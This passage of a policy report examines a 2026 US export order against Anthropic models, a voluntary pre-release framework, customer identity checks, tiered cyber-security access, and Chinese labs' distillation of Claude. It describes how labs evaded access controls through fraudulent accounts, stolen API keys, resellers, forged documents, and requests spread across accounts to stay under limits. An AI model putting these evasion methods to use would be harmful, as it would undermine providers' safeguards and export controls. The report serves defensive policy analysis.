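A court nearly had to decide whether the order was lawful. Legion LegalTech, an American company that makes software for lawsuits and has staff in Canada, sued the government in Washington on 23 June. It claimed a contractual right to use Fable 5, which it said was "integral to building and operating its platform", according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5 ban* (2026). Legion asked the judge to cancel the order, arguing that it exceeded the Export Control Reform Act. It also argued that a model's answers are "informational materials", which a separate law on economic sanctions protects from restriction.

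Legion dropped the case after Anthropic restored access, so *Legion LegalTech v. United States* produced no ruling on these issues. One of Legion's lawyers, Diana Shutzer, said the case was about whether an agency could shut down commercial AI "without warning, without evidence, and without process", according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*. Anthropic never sued over the order. It had confidentially filed for a stock-market listing, and it got the models back through negotiation in less than three weeks, probably sooner than it would have through a court.

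Two Democrats and two Republicans in the House had sent Lutnick twelve questions on 18 June. In their letter, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations to the "Claude Mythos 5"* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026), they asked what evidence he had of a military-intelligence risk, whether other public models had the same abilities, and whether the department had judged them by the same standard. They also asked what would persuade him to restore access, and who would decide. They asked for answers by 26 June, the day he sent the second letter.

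The criticism at the July hearing came from both parties. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, complained that the department was making policy through private letters instead of rules that apply equally to everyone. Keith Self, a Republican, asked whether Congress should examine the agency's policies before paying for more enforcement. Kessler replied that he did not think more regulation "equates to more national security". His reply did not address the complaint about private letters, since a published rule could have been narrower than the letter.

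### The voluntary framework and GPT-5.6

Ten days before the letter, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which set up a voluntary system for examining advanced models before release. *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI*, by the law firm Fenwick, describes the steps. Officials use a classified benchmark to decide which systems are "covered frontier models". The developer can then give the government up to 30 days to study a covered model before sharing it with trusted partners, and a public release usually follows. The order expressly rules out mandatory licensing. The White House had not finished the framework in June, so Lutnick was not enforcing it against Anthropic. Anthropic had also let officials test Fable 5 in advance.

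On 26 June, OpenAI, Anthropic's main American rival, announced GPT-5.6 but gave it only to a small group of partners, whose names it had shared with the government. It said officials had asked for this, and called it a short-term step while they worked out a repeatable process. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the company did not think the process was quite optimal. On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch. The journalist Lee (2026) argued in *The US now has a de facto model licensing system* that the OpenAI case showed the government was not singling Anthropic out. The case weakens the idea that the June letter was only revenge, but the government had threatened Anthropic with prosecution rather than making a request, as it did with OpenAI.

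The administration says it finished the framework on 1 August, but did not publish it. A month later, the campaign group Protect Democracy sued for the text, the names of the participating companies and the legal basis (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*). On 29 September the White House added another executive order and an accord with the industry. The vice president presented these as a way of working with companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*).

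### Licensing in practice?

Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues in the Center's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) that the result is in effect a licensing system. No single step amounts to licensing, he writes, but together the steps let the president decide what standards a model must meet, who gets it early and when the public can have it. He accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate, and objects mainly to the secrecy and the scope for favouritism. In *The Many Open Questions* (2026), published in October in the legal publication Lawfare, he noted that outsiders still did not know which models the framework covers, who has access to it, or whether it prevents companies from sharing models with foreign governments.

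People with quite different politics reached the same conclusion. On 26 June, *What Should Be Done* (2026), by a writer at the Foundation for American Innovation, called the executive order an involuntary approval system in practice. *The Fable Fiasco*, from the free-market R Street Institute, described the June letter as the preclearance that the order had disclaimed.

The description fits what happened to OpenAI in June and July, when it waited for the government before widely selling a finished product. The best evidence that OpenAI was not waiting merely out of courtesy comes from Kessler. Asked in July how the government could make the next developer come forward, he said companies now knew that BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the order's process.

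A company applying for an ordinary export licence can see which products need one and read the policy officials will use to judge its application, but a developer facing this framework has no published standard to meet. The framework also seems to have gaps that a real licensing law would not, since Allen describes it as covering models whose developers do not release their code. Outsiders cannot judge how strict it has been since August, because the government could be approving everything within days or quietly asking for major changes.

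The order threatens prosecution on the theory that access to a model is an export, which no court has tested. A developer that thought the theory was wrong would have to defy the order by keeping its model running and wait for a judge to agree. Anthropic publicly disputed the government's facts on 12 June but switched off both models that evening.

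## What a model provider would check before opening an account

The June letter gave Anthropic 90 minutes to work out which of its users were foreign. A provider with months to prepare could ask customers for documents when they sign up, as banks do. No general US rule requires providers of hosted models to do this, but Anthropic, OpenAI and Google already check some customers, mainly those who want a model's help with hacking tools. Their programmes are a good guide to what a know-your-customer (KYC) rule would involve.

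### Whom to check

The choice of users determines how intrusive the rule is.

| Who faces the check | Advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Every user | Nobody can avoid it by choosing a different plan | Nearly all the people it burdens are harmless |
| Foreign users | It matches the reach of export law | The provider must question everybody to find the foreigners |
| Heavy users | It finds customers who may be copying a model through its answers | One dangerous answer may be all a user needs |
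| Users of the most capable models | Most people keep their privacy | Someone has to redraw the line as models improve |

A bill in Congress comes close to the first option. It would make AI chatbot users prove their age, and typing in a date of birth would not be enough, according to IBTimes UK's *What Is GUARD Act?*. But a company can establish that someone is over 18 without learning their name, and an export rule would require the company to know it.

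Even if the rule applied only to foreigners, providers would have to question every customer, as in the 2024 proposal for cloud companies, because they can't tell an American who refuses to show identity documents from a foreigner who refuses.

Some developers have considered using volume instead to decide whom to screen. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, quote a policy of applying KYC screening to users with high output needs. This is a suitable check for distillation, which requires a great many answers, though a patient customer can spread the work over several accounts.

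*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) proposes stricter checks on users of more capable models. People could use deliberately limited educational models anonymously. Researchers would have to register and identify themselves to use stronger models. Only vetted organisations could use models at or near the frontier, and only for approved purposes.

A sensible rule would probably combine the last two options and check anyone who wants the most dangerous abilities or whose use becomes unusually heavy. Like the terms on which Fable 5 returned, it would rely on safeguards to protect the ordinary model from foreign spies.

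### The bank rule as a template

American banks follow a customer identification rule that comes before the ownership check described earlier. It implements section 326 of the USA PATRIOT Act, according to FinCEN's *Interagency Interpretive Guidance on Customer Identification Program Requirements*.

eCFR's *Customer identification program requirements for banks* sets out the steps. Before opening an account, the bank collects the customer's name, address and an identification number, plus a date of birth if the customer is an individual. Within a reasonable time afterwards, it must verify enough of this to form "a reasonable belief that it knows the true identity of each customer". It can inspect a passport or a company's articles of incorporation. It can also compare the customer's details with a credit agency's records or ask another bank for a reference. It then checks the name against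 government lists of suspected terrorists.

The bank also has to have written procedures for when verification fails. These should cover when it will refuse an account, what a customer may do while the bank is still checking, when it will close the account and when it will report the customer to the authorities. An AI provider could copy these procedures almost word for word.

Other parts of the bank's identity check would not work well for a model provider. A foreigner can give the bank a US taxpayer number instead of a passport number, so the French engineer in Boston could open an account without the bank recording a French passport. A provider enforcing a nationality rule could not rely on a taxpayer number alone.

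A model provider also needs to finish its checks before it unlocks a model's ability to write working attack code, because it can't take back code that a customer gets on the first day. A bank can open an account first and finish its checks later because it can usually freeze the money.

Banks may also rely on another bank's identity check if that bank is federally regulated and certifies its programme every year. AI providers have no equivalent regulator, so a customer of three providers may have to scan the same passport three times. A licensed verification company could check each customer once for all providers, although a mistake would then affect all of them.

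A bank account has an owner and perhaps a few signatories. Ansari (2026) points out in *Beyond Training* that checks on large cloud customers typically cover identifiable companies running long jobs, while checks on model use must cover huge numbers of small requests, many of them sent by programs.

### What the papers prove

| Evidence | What it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Passport and live photograph | Identity and one nationality | Other citizenships, and who uses the account later |
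| Driving licence and live photograph | Identity | Nationality |
| Payment record | Someone with this name has a card or bank account | Whether the payer is the user |
| Network address | Roughly where the connection comes from | The user's real location, if a VPN hides it |
| Company register | The company exists | Who ultimately controls it, in many countries |
| Ownership declaration | What the customer says about its owners | Whether the customer is telling the truth |
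| Stated purpose | Something to compare with later use | What the customer really intends |

The provider uses the live photograph to check that the document belongs to the person holding the phone. Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* asks for an original passport, driving licence or national identity card, and may ask for a selfie. The company rejects photocopies, screenshots and digital licences. OpenAI's *API Organization Verification* describes similar rules but also lists residence permits and employment authorisation cards as acceptable. OpenAI lets each person verify only one account or organisation.

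Both companies accept a driving licence, which shows a customer's identity but not necessarily their nationality. The French engineer could pass with a Massachusetts licence and still count as a foreign person under the June letter. A rule that required proof of nationality would have to accept fewer types of document, and roughly half of Americans have no valid passport.

The rule would also have to specify whether residence or citizenship counts. In *Organization Verification Policy*, a post on OpenAI's forum, a user asked whether a Russian identity document made someone ineligible wherever they lived. A provider should check passports only if it wants to exclude Russian citizens. If it wants to exclude people in Russia, it should check residence, because checking passports instead will turn away Russians who left years ago and accept a foreigner working in Moscow.

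OpenAI asks companies for their legal name, address and intended use, and may ask for a tax or registration number. It may check the answers against official registers and screen the company for risk. Anthropic asks for the company's name, address and registration number, and an identity document from the person applying. Neither published list includes a declaration of ownership, though a reviewer could look up the owners or ask for more documents.

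In *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025), Anthropic barred organisations whose ownership puts them under the control of places where it does not sell, such as China. This includes any organisation more than 50 percent owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in those places. Anthropic's reasons were that governments can compel such companies to hand over data or help intelligence agencies, and that the companies could use distillation to build rival models. The Decoder reported that the ban also covered access through cloud services.

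This test would bar the hypothetical Singapore company with a Shenzhen parent. For an equal joint venture, the provider would need other evidence of control, because Anthropic's numerical test applies only above 50 percent ownership, whereas BIS's suspended affiliates rule applies at 50 percent or more. The numerical test also applies to corporate owners, not individuals, so a Chinese citizen in Berlin who personally owns a German company would not fail it.

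Anthropic's regional restrictions are its own terms, not export law. It writes them into its commercial contracts, so they bind a customer's users as well as the customer. A customer that lies about its owners breaks the contract, and the usual remedy is to close the account.

### Graded access for security work

Providers have gone furthest in checking customers who want help with cybersecurity, because attackers and defenders ask for the same things. Code that exploits a flaw can show that a repair works, or it can break into a machine that lacks the repair.

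OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) compares responses at three levels of access. The standard model refused to write code demonstrating a published flaw in a web framework. With verified access, the same model wrote the code and a test server, but refused to attack a live website. GPT‑5.5‑Cyber, a version for more closely vetted defenders, accepted that request too.

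The idea behind such programmes is called "differential access". A developer with a weak model should encourage every defender to use it. As models become more dangerous, the developer should become more selective. For the most dangerous models, it should refuse access by default and make exceptions only for a few trusted defenders, chosen partly for their importance to society and partly for how safely they can handle the model.

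The main argument for this approach is that attackers will eventually get similar abilities elsewhere, by stealing a model or waiting for a downloadable one, so withholding them from defenders wastes time that could be spent on repairs. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* gives this as the reason for Project Glasswing, which let a small group of organisations fix their software before comparable models spread. However, a rural hospital may need help more than a bank does while being much less able to keep a powerful model secure.

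In April 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI disagreed about how selective to be in granting access. Anthropic was giving about 40 organisations access to Mythos Preview, while OpenAI was making its cyber tools available more widely to people who verified their identities, according to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026). OpenAI planned to reach thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI expands its cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted researchers*.

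Anthropic has since moved towards OpenAI's approach, and its *Cyber Verification Program* now has three tiers. Defense Access covers work such as analysing malware and confirming flaws, and individuals can apply. Red Team Access is for organisations that test systems by attacking them with permission. Specialized Access is for testing power grids, flight systems and similar targets, and Anthropic reviews those applications with the US government.

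*Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (OpenAI, 2026) describes two tiers of access. Daybreak Blue removes some of the filters around the general model. Daybreak Red adds GPT-5.6-Cyber, which OpenAI trained for security work. On OpenAI's own test of requests for advanced hacking work, the general model completed 1.5 percent with its filters and 2 percent with Blue access, while GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95 percent. Nearly all the additional danger measured by that test comes with Red, so the strictest checks should apply to that tier.

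Google took a narrower approach in September with its Fairwind Program. Flynn (2026), in *Proactive cyber defense for governments and enterprises*, said the program had more than 650 partners and would prioritize governments, infrastructure operators and major technology platforms. Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program* adds that the company investigates each applicant's security history and ethical record. Partners may not resell or share access.

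| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can individuals join? | For Defense Access only | Yes, for either tier | The programme is for organisations |
| Main check | Identity, plus proof of security work for the higher tiers | Identity, plus legal promises about use | Background check on the organisation |
| Login security | Phishing-resistant login, for Defense from 15 December 2026 | Hardware keys for individual accounts | Phishing-resistant login |

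An independent researcher could therefore apply for OpenAI's most permissive tier but only for Anthropic's lowest. Verified users also don't always get full access. Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check* reports that OpenAI blocked exploit creation for the time being when it released the model, and promised Daybreak users more access later.

### Staff who share an account

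A law firm's account may have 500 users whom the provider has never met. In practice, providers verify the company and the person applying on its behalf, then make the company responsible for its staff.

Anthropic lets administrators turn on security access for particular roles or workspaces. It limits Red Team Access to 75 people and Specialized Access to 25, counting every administrator. A company that exceeds the limit on Anthropic's developer platform loses access in all its workspaces until it is back under it. Google limits use to internal security teams and requires partners to track what each employee does.

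These arrangements work only if strangers cannot use the account. Many programs log in with an API key, a kind of password that anyone can copy. Anthropic allows Defense members on its developer platform to use only keys that expire within seven days, and from 15 December it will not allow them to use keys. These rules may keep out more intruders than the passport check, which proves who opened the account but not who uses it later.

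Nationality checks would be much harder to delegate. Techzine reported that Anthropic's revised policy on identity checks did not apply to business customers, so the policy would still have missed the Canadian at the New York law firm. The firm could ask its employees for citizenship papers, but employers who do this carelessly can break discrimination law. In 2023 General Motors agreed to pay $365,000 to settle a Justice Department claim that its export checks had discriminated against non-citizen workers. A government that wanted employers to check nationality would have to tell them exactly which papers they could request.

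### An application from Tallinn

Suppose a firm in Tallinn, Estonia, breaks into clients' computer systems with their permission and reports the weaknesses. The firm is three years old and has six employees. Its two founders own 40 percent each, and a company in Shenzhen, China, owns the other 20 percent. The firm wants to use Claude for its work. The firm and the reviewer's judgements are invented, but the requirements are Anthropic's.

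One of the founders applies as the account's administrator, giving the firm's legal name, address and registration number. She holds up her passport and takes a selfie. Estonia has a public company register, so a reviewer can quickly confirm that the firm exists and when it began.

The Shenzhen stake is well below 50 percent, but Anthropic's policy also covers control by other means. A careful reviewer would therefore ask to see the shareholders' agreement. In this case the investor cannot appoint a director or see clients' reports.

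The firm needs Red Team Access because it writes and runs exploits. A larger competitor could show a testing accreditation or membership of an international security body. Anthropic has another route for smaller firms without such proofs, which requires all of the following:

- a business registration at least a year old
- public information about the firm's testing services
- at least two testers with recognised certificates
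- a redacted contract or test report, or a client's reference, from the past 12 months

The firm has all four, but one tester's certificate is in her maiden name. Anthropic tells applicants to make sure names match, so she includes her marriage certificate. The firm must also declare that it runs background checks, controls its employees' devices and restricts their outgoing network connections. Its testers have been using their own laptops, so it buys six new ones.

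Anthropic aims to decide on Defense Access in two days and on Red Team Access in two weeks, although demand has slowed Red Team decisions. An applicant that already qualifies for the lower tier can use it while waiting. The reviewer then grants Red Team Access for the named testers.

The firm still cannot use the model for clients, because approval covers only an organisation's own systems. It has to apply again to run a "managed service", in which its staff operate the model and clients see only the finished report. The reviewer approves this application after about another week, and the firm can start work about a month after it first applied.

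If the shareholders' agreement had given the investor a right to inspect the firm's work, refusal would have been reasonable. Under the October 2026 edition of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, the risk that someone could divert the model's abilities or compel access to them is a reason to turn an organisation down. The firm could have kept using the public models and applied again after seven days.

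Nobody asked the testers about their citizenship. Most of the evidence was about whether the firm does the work it describes, which a criminal would find harder to fake than an address. An intelligence service could still produce that evidence by running a genuine testing company for a year.

### Most flags would be wrong

Checking millions of people poses a further problem, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose a provider has 10 million accounts and the rules prohibit 1 in 10,000 of their owners. The provider's check catches 90 percent of the prohibited accounts and wrongly flags 1 percent of the rest.

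| | Prohibited | Permitted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 900 | 99,990 | 100,890 |
| Not flagged | 100 | 9,899,010 | 9,899,110 |
| All accounts | 1,000 | 9,999,000 | 10,000,000 |

The share of flags that are right is:

900 ÷ 100,890 ≈ 0.9 percent

More than 99 of every 100 flagged customers have done nothing wrong, because permitted accounts far outnumber prohibited ones and even a small error rate wrongly flags many of them. If a reviewer spent ten minutes on each flag, clearing them all would take about nine people a year.

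The same check's flags are right much more often in a smaller, riskier group. If 50,000 customers apply for access to a model's most dangerous abilities and 1 in 100 is prohibited, the check would catch 450 of the 500 prohibited customers and wrongly flag 495 others. Almost half its flags would be right, which is a strong argument for tiers. In either case, a flag should lead to a question or a request for another document, because closing accounts automatically would mostly punish innocent customers.

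Real document and face checks can wrongly reject more than the assumed 1 percent of genuine users. *A large-scale study of performance and equity of commercial remote identity verification technologies across demographics* (Fatima, Schuckers and colleagues, 2024) tested five systems on 3,991 people. Two treated demographic groups evenly, but one of those two wrongly rejected 10.5 percent of genuine users, with a margin of error of 4.5 points. Another system rejected Black users and people with darker skin more often than others. At 10.5 percent, more than a million honest customers in the example would fail the first time, although many would pass on a second try with better lighting.

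Impostors also get through. In 2024 a reporter at 404 Media passed a cryptocurrency exchange's identity check with a $15 fake document from a website. Requiring a live photograph makes this harder, unless the fake passport shows the customer's own face.

### Refusals and people without papers

OpenAI tells rejected customers that staff cannot override the result or give further details about the decision, and its *Why am I being asked to verify my identity?* says the company cannot make exceptions. These rules stop a fraudster from persuading a support agent to reverse a rejection, but they also stop staff from correcting honest mistakes. In *Requesting Staff Assistance*, a developer describes submitting a Taiwanese identity card in Chinese for an account with an English name. The system reported a mismatch and locked, and he could not try again with his passport. This is one person's report,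 but mismatches between scripts must be common.

Anthropic lets customers attempt verification several times and then contact its staff, who can look at the verification records when they review an appeal. This is a better model for a rule. A provider could tell the customer whether the problem was the document, the photograph or the company's records without revealing which clue made it suspicious. It could also have someone other than the first reviewer decide the appeal.

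The World Bank has estimated that about 850 million people, many of them children, lack official proof of identity. Others have documents that providers reject, such as the temporary paper licence an American driver may carry while waiting for a new card. Under the bank rule, by contrast, banks must plan for customers who cannot produce photo identification. AI providers could do the same by accepting confirmation of identity from a bank, an employer or a university.

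The best reply to this objection is that a refusal need not cut anyone off completely. OpenAI lets people who fail verification keep the access they already have. If checks apply only to the most dangerous abilities, someone without a passport loses access to an attack tool but can still get help with a job application. This reply fails if a government requires identity documents from every user.

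### Storing the evidence

Privacy is the most serious objection to checking everyone. People ask chatbots about illnesses, debts and divorces, and some would stop if their conversations were linked to their passports. Techzine noted that Anthropic might store a scan of the customer's identity document and a "facial geometry template", which some countries' laws treat as biometric data. If the facial data were stolen, the customer could not replace it as they could a password.

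Documents that users submit for verification can leak. In October 2025 the chat service Discord said that an attack on an outside contractor might have exposed photographs of identity documents from about 70,000 users. Many had sent them in to appeal decisions about their age, so the appeals process had created a new collection of sensitive documents.

Persona, an outside verification company, stores the document images and selfies for Anthropic. Anthropic can view them on Persona's system when necessary but does not copy them, and it promises not to train models on the data. Keeping passports separate from conversations helps, but it makes Persona an attractive target for attackers.

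Anthropic uses a less intrusive design for age checks. Yoti, a British company, estimates the customer's age from a selfie or reads it from a document, deletes the images, and reports only whether the customer passed. Export checks would have to retain more information, because investigators may later need to know who held an account, and a provider must be able to search for a name that the government adds to a list.

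A bank must keep a customer's identifying details for five years after the account closes, but it can keep a description of the document it relied on instead of a picture. As a compromise, an AI provider could do the same and delete the photographs once the time for an appeal has passed. Five years still seems long for a customer who used a model only briefly.

### The cost to providers

Checking a customer can be cheap. Didit, which sells verification services, advertises company checks from $2 each, including registry data and the names of beneficial owners. At that price, a provider with 5,000 business customers would pay $10,000. But $2 is a vendor's advertised starting price, and it excludes the cost of staff to investigate doubtful cases, answer appeals and protect the records.

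Those costs weigh more on small providers, because a company with 5,000 customers needs a compliance officer and a lawyer just as one with 5 million does. A rule that covered every hosted model could push small companies out of the market and leave their customers with only the largest providers. The best answer is to exempt any provider, large or small, whose models have no dangerous abilities. Exempting all small providers would be a mistake, because a small company can host a very capable model.

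The checks also burden small customers. The Tallinn firm had to buy laptops and spend a month on applications, which a large bank would hardly notice. OpenAI has promised $1 billion of subsidised Daybreak access over six months for local governments, community banks, nonprofits and others. The subsidy helps pay for the model, but a town council with one computer technician may still struggle to meet the security conditions.

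Providers also lose foreign customers. In 2025 an Anthropic executive told the Financial Times that excluding Chinese-owned companies would cost the company revenue in the low hundreds of millions of dollars. Anthropic's sales were then running at over $5 billion a year, so the loss was probably a few percent. That estimate is for banning a group of customers. Nobody has published a good estimate of how many honest foreigners would leave if a provider asked for a passport. Some surely would, especially if a rival asked for only an email address. Governments could reduce the loss by agreeing on similar rules, but customers who object to any check could still switch to a model they can run on their own computers.

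## Watching accounts after they open, and dealing with resellers

The Tallinn firm's papers prove who opened its account, but if a stranger copied one of its API keys six months later, the provider would still see a verified Estonian customer. According to Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report* (2026), resale services give Chinese laboratories access to Claude through keys stolen from legitimate companies and accounts opened under false identities.

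The person using a model is sometimes several steps removed from the account holder. Anthropic says that the Chinese developer Moonshot forwarded almost 300,000 of its own customers' requests to Claude in one ten-day period and presented the answers as coming from its Kimi model. One customer, whom Anthropic believes was probably affiliated with the Chinese army, asked for an analysis of surveillance footage of a single person. The requests reached Anthropic through a network of fraudulent accounts, most of which appeared to be in Singapore and Japan. Checking the account holders' passports would not have identified the customers making the requests.

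### The campaigns disclosed in February 2026

In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese laboratories of getting around its ban on Chinese customers to train their own models on Claude's answers. It counted more than 16 million exchanges, each a request and its answer, through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed over 13 million of these exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek.

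The laboratories wanted Claude's skill at programming, reasoning and using software tools. DeepSeek also had Claude grade answers, which gave it scores for training its own model. Anthropic said it had traced the campaigns through internet addresses and technical details of the requests, some of which matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. It detected MiniMax's campaign while it was still running. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

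OpenAI and Google have reported similar activity. All three companies have a commercial interest in the subject, and outsiders have mostly had to rely on what the companies report. Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* suggests that a government assessment could correct this weakness.

### Why a limit on each account does little

The February figures give a surprisingly low average:

16,000,000 ÷ 24,000 ≈ 670 exchanges per account

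Anthropic did not say how long the campaigns lasted, so there is no daily rate, but later disclosures make it possible to calculate one. *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* (Uren, 2026) describes a campaign that Anthropic attributed to operators affiliated with Alibaba, and Anthropic's September report covers several more.

| Campaign | Accounts | Exchanges | Period | Average per account per day |
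|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba, 22 April to 5 June | About 25,000 | 28.8 million | 45 days | 26 |
| Alibaba at its peak | Over 3,500 | Nearly 3 million | 1 day | About 860 |
| Moonshot's forwarded requests | 5,380 | Almost 300,000 | 10 days | 6 |
| Xiaomi | Over 1,500 | Over 400,000 | 20 days | 13 |

A programmer working with an AI agent can easily send several hundred requests a day, because the agent may make a new one each time it reads a file or runs a test. A limit of 100 a day would stop many honest programmers, yet three of the four averages in the table are far below it. Some accounts were much busier than these averages. Moonshot used "hundreds" of accounts for its 3.4 million exchanges in the February disclosure, so even with 999 accounts it must have averaged about 3,400 exchanges on each. A limit would catch accounts like those, but the laboratory could respond by spreading the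 work over more accounts.

Limits still force a laboratory to obtain more accounts. If every account stopped working after 100 exchanges, collecting 16 million exchanges would take 160,000 accounts. At hypothetical prices of $5 and $100 per account, that would cost $800,000, which a large technology company could easily afford, or $16 million. Limits therefore work much better when combined with identity checks, which raise the price of each account. A provider could set a low limit for new, unverified accounts and relax it for customers it knows.

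### Finding accounts that belong together

Each account can seem ordinary on its own, so the provider has to look for connections between accounts. CNAS's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) divides the evidence into what customers ask, who they say they are, where they connect from and how they behave over time. DeepSeek's accounts, for example, shared payment methods and sent similar traffic at coordinated times.

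Each request can be harmless on its own. In Anthropic's example, a user asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst and explain its reasoning, as any business might. The request becomes suspicious when variations of it arrive tens of thousands of times from hundreds of accounts, all aimed at the same narrow skill.

Resellers make the pattern harder to see by mixing a laboratory's requests with those of ordinary customers. One network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once. Forwarded requests are even harder to detect, because Moonshot's customers were real people with genuine questions. Anthropic now tries to work out which organisation is behind a group of accounts before acting, since banning them one at a time lets the reseller replace them. This approach may also cut off innocent customers who bought access through the same reseller.

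### Asking for identification again

When Anthropic sees signs of resale or use from a country it does not serve, it can require the account holder to verify their identity, and it bans those who fail. As with tiered access, checking a suspicious group produces far fewer false alarms than checking everyone.

A second check also tests whether the person who opened the account is still available, so someone who bought the account from a stranger may have trouble passing it. But Uren reports that some resellers use forged documents, and that others pay people in poor countries to pass the checks in person. Repeated checks therefore make reselling accounts more expensive but don't end it.

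When a company account shows a sudden change, such as in volume, country or payment method, the provider can ask the company whether it recognises the traffic, then replace the API key. This would be better than checking the administrator's passport again, which would not reveal a stolen key. A yearly check of every customer would be simpler to write into a rule, but it could miss a distillation campaign, which can be over in two weeks.

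### Cloud marketplaces and routing services

Many customers never deal with a model's developer. They might use Claude through Amazon's cloud or through a routing service such as OpenRouter, which gives programmers one connection to many companies' models. CNAS traced who can see what along each route.

| Route | What the developer can see | Who may know the customer |
|---|---|---|
| The developer's own API | The requests, account, network address and behaviour | The developer |
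| A cloud marketplace | Possibly very little | The cloud company |
| A routing service connected to the developer | The requests, under the routing service's account | The routing service |
| An unofficial reseller | The requests, under false or stolen accounts | The reseller, if anyone |

Amazon promises cloud customers that their inputs and outputs "are not shared with any model providers". Hospitals and banks have good reasons to want that promise, but it also keeps Anthropic from watching for distillation on Amazon's cloud. Amazon can watch instead, but it has less reason to because it earns money from the traffic and does not depend on any one model staying ahead. A routing service has a similar incentive and no general duty to tell the model's developer who its customers are. Customers can also run routing software themselves, in which case no intermediary has records.

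A rule for models could build on the reseller duties in the 2024 proposal for cloud providers. It could require a reseller to verify its customers and attach a code number to each customer's requests. The developer could then see that 50,000 requests came from one customer without learning the customer's name, and could ask the reseller to investigate. Cloud companies could keep the contents of requests private and run the developer's detection software themselves.

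This would work for companies that want to remain authorised sellers. An unofficial reseller would ignore the rule, and a dishonest authorised one could give a single laboratory a thousand code numbers. The developer would need to audit resellers and cut off those whose records were false. A reseller can also hide who runs it. According to Anthropic, MiniMax used a shell company to run a service that sold access only to Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, and did not disclose its connection to the service.

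### What audits of unofficial resale found

Chinese users can buy access to Claude for 70 to 90 percent less than the official price, according to Uren. The customers include students, professors and programmers as well as AI companies. CNAS found that the leading Claude reseller on Chinese shopping sites had completed more than 50,000 transactions, and that one resale company listed bans among its normal expenses.

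Two groups of researchers tested such services in 2026. *Real Money, Fake Models* identified 17 unofficial services that 187 academic papers had used, then examined three in detail. Their performance differed from the official model's by up to 47 percent, and they failed about 46 percent of the tests that checked whether they were running the advertised model. *Your Agent Is Mine* tested 28 paid routing services and 400 free ones. Nine inserted malicious code into answers, and 17 accessed cloud credentials that the researchers had planted as bait.

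These audits are good evidence that a market exists and that its customers take serious risks. They do not measure how many people use it, how many fraudulent accounts supply it or how much of the traffic is distillation. Neither sample was random, so the failure rates may not apply to resellers in general. Model substitution also makes access harder to estimate, because some people who pay for Claude get answers from a cheaper model.

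Some resellers save their customers' conversations and sell them. SenseTime, another Chinese AI company, bought such transcripts from outside vendors for its distillation work, according to Anthropic. No identity check on SenseTime could have prevented this, because buying transcripts doesn't require an account.

### Sharing findings between companies

When a laboratory divides its requests among Anthropic, OpenAI and two cloud companies, each company sees only part of the campaign. The companies could combine what they know, but they are cautious because US antitrust law limits cooperation between competitors and the US Stored Communications Act restricts when a provider may disclose customers' messages and records. The act has an exception for protecting the provider's own rights or property, but CNAS says it is unsettled whether this exception covers industry-wide sharing.

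CNAS suggests that companies share account details, network patterns and "hashes", which are short codes calculated from the text of suspicious requests. Companies could compare the codes without showing one another the text. An ordinary hash changes completely if a single word changes, so they would need a version that also recognises near matches. They would also need a way to correct mistakes, because a customer wrongly banned by one provider can go to another, but a shared blacklist could shut that customer out everywhere.

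The proposed Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act would remove much of the antitrust risk. *Reps. Whitesides and Latta, Sens. Schiff and Banks Introduce Bipartisan Bill*, from the office of Rep. George Whitesides, describes an exemption for companies that share information in good faith solely to deal with AI security risks. The Attorney General could ask a court to stop anyone who abused the exemption. Google and several AI safety groups support the bill.

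The exemption would also let companies agree to delay or limit the release of high-risk models if they gave written notice first. This provision deserves more scrutiny than the rest of the bill, because an agreement to hold back products could benefit companies that are behind their rivals, while sharing details of fraudulent accounts does little harm to competition. Congress could exempt the sharing of account details without exempting agreements to delay or limit releases.

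Under a separate bipartisan bill, the National Institute of Standards and Technology would develop guidance on distillation (Johnson, 2026, *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*). Neither bill appears to have become law.

### Reports to the government

American banks generally have to report suspicious transactions to the Treasury. No federal law appears to require model providers to report suspected distillation, but when Anthropic regained the right to sell Fable 5 abroad, it promised to report malicious activity. It had already given senators its evidence about Alibaba in a letter dated 10 June, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses*.

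Reporting would be most useful if it covered accounts that several providers had seen and if officials replied with what they knew. A company may recognise a group of linked accounts without knowing that a sanctioned laboratory is paying for them, but an intelligence agency may know this. Requiring companies to report every unusual customer would be much less useful, because officials would receive thousands of reports about harmless activity, such as programmers leaving an agent running overnight.

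### The White House memorandum and the Model Theft Act

On 23 April 2026 the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy issued a memorandum accusing foreign groups, mainly in China, of industrial-scale distillation. The office promised to share information with American companies, help them coordinate and develop good practice with them. It also promised to "explore" ways to hold the foreign groups accountable. The next day, the State Department reportedly told its diplomats to warn other governments about DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax.

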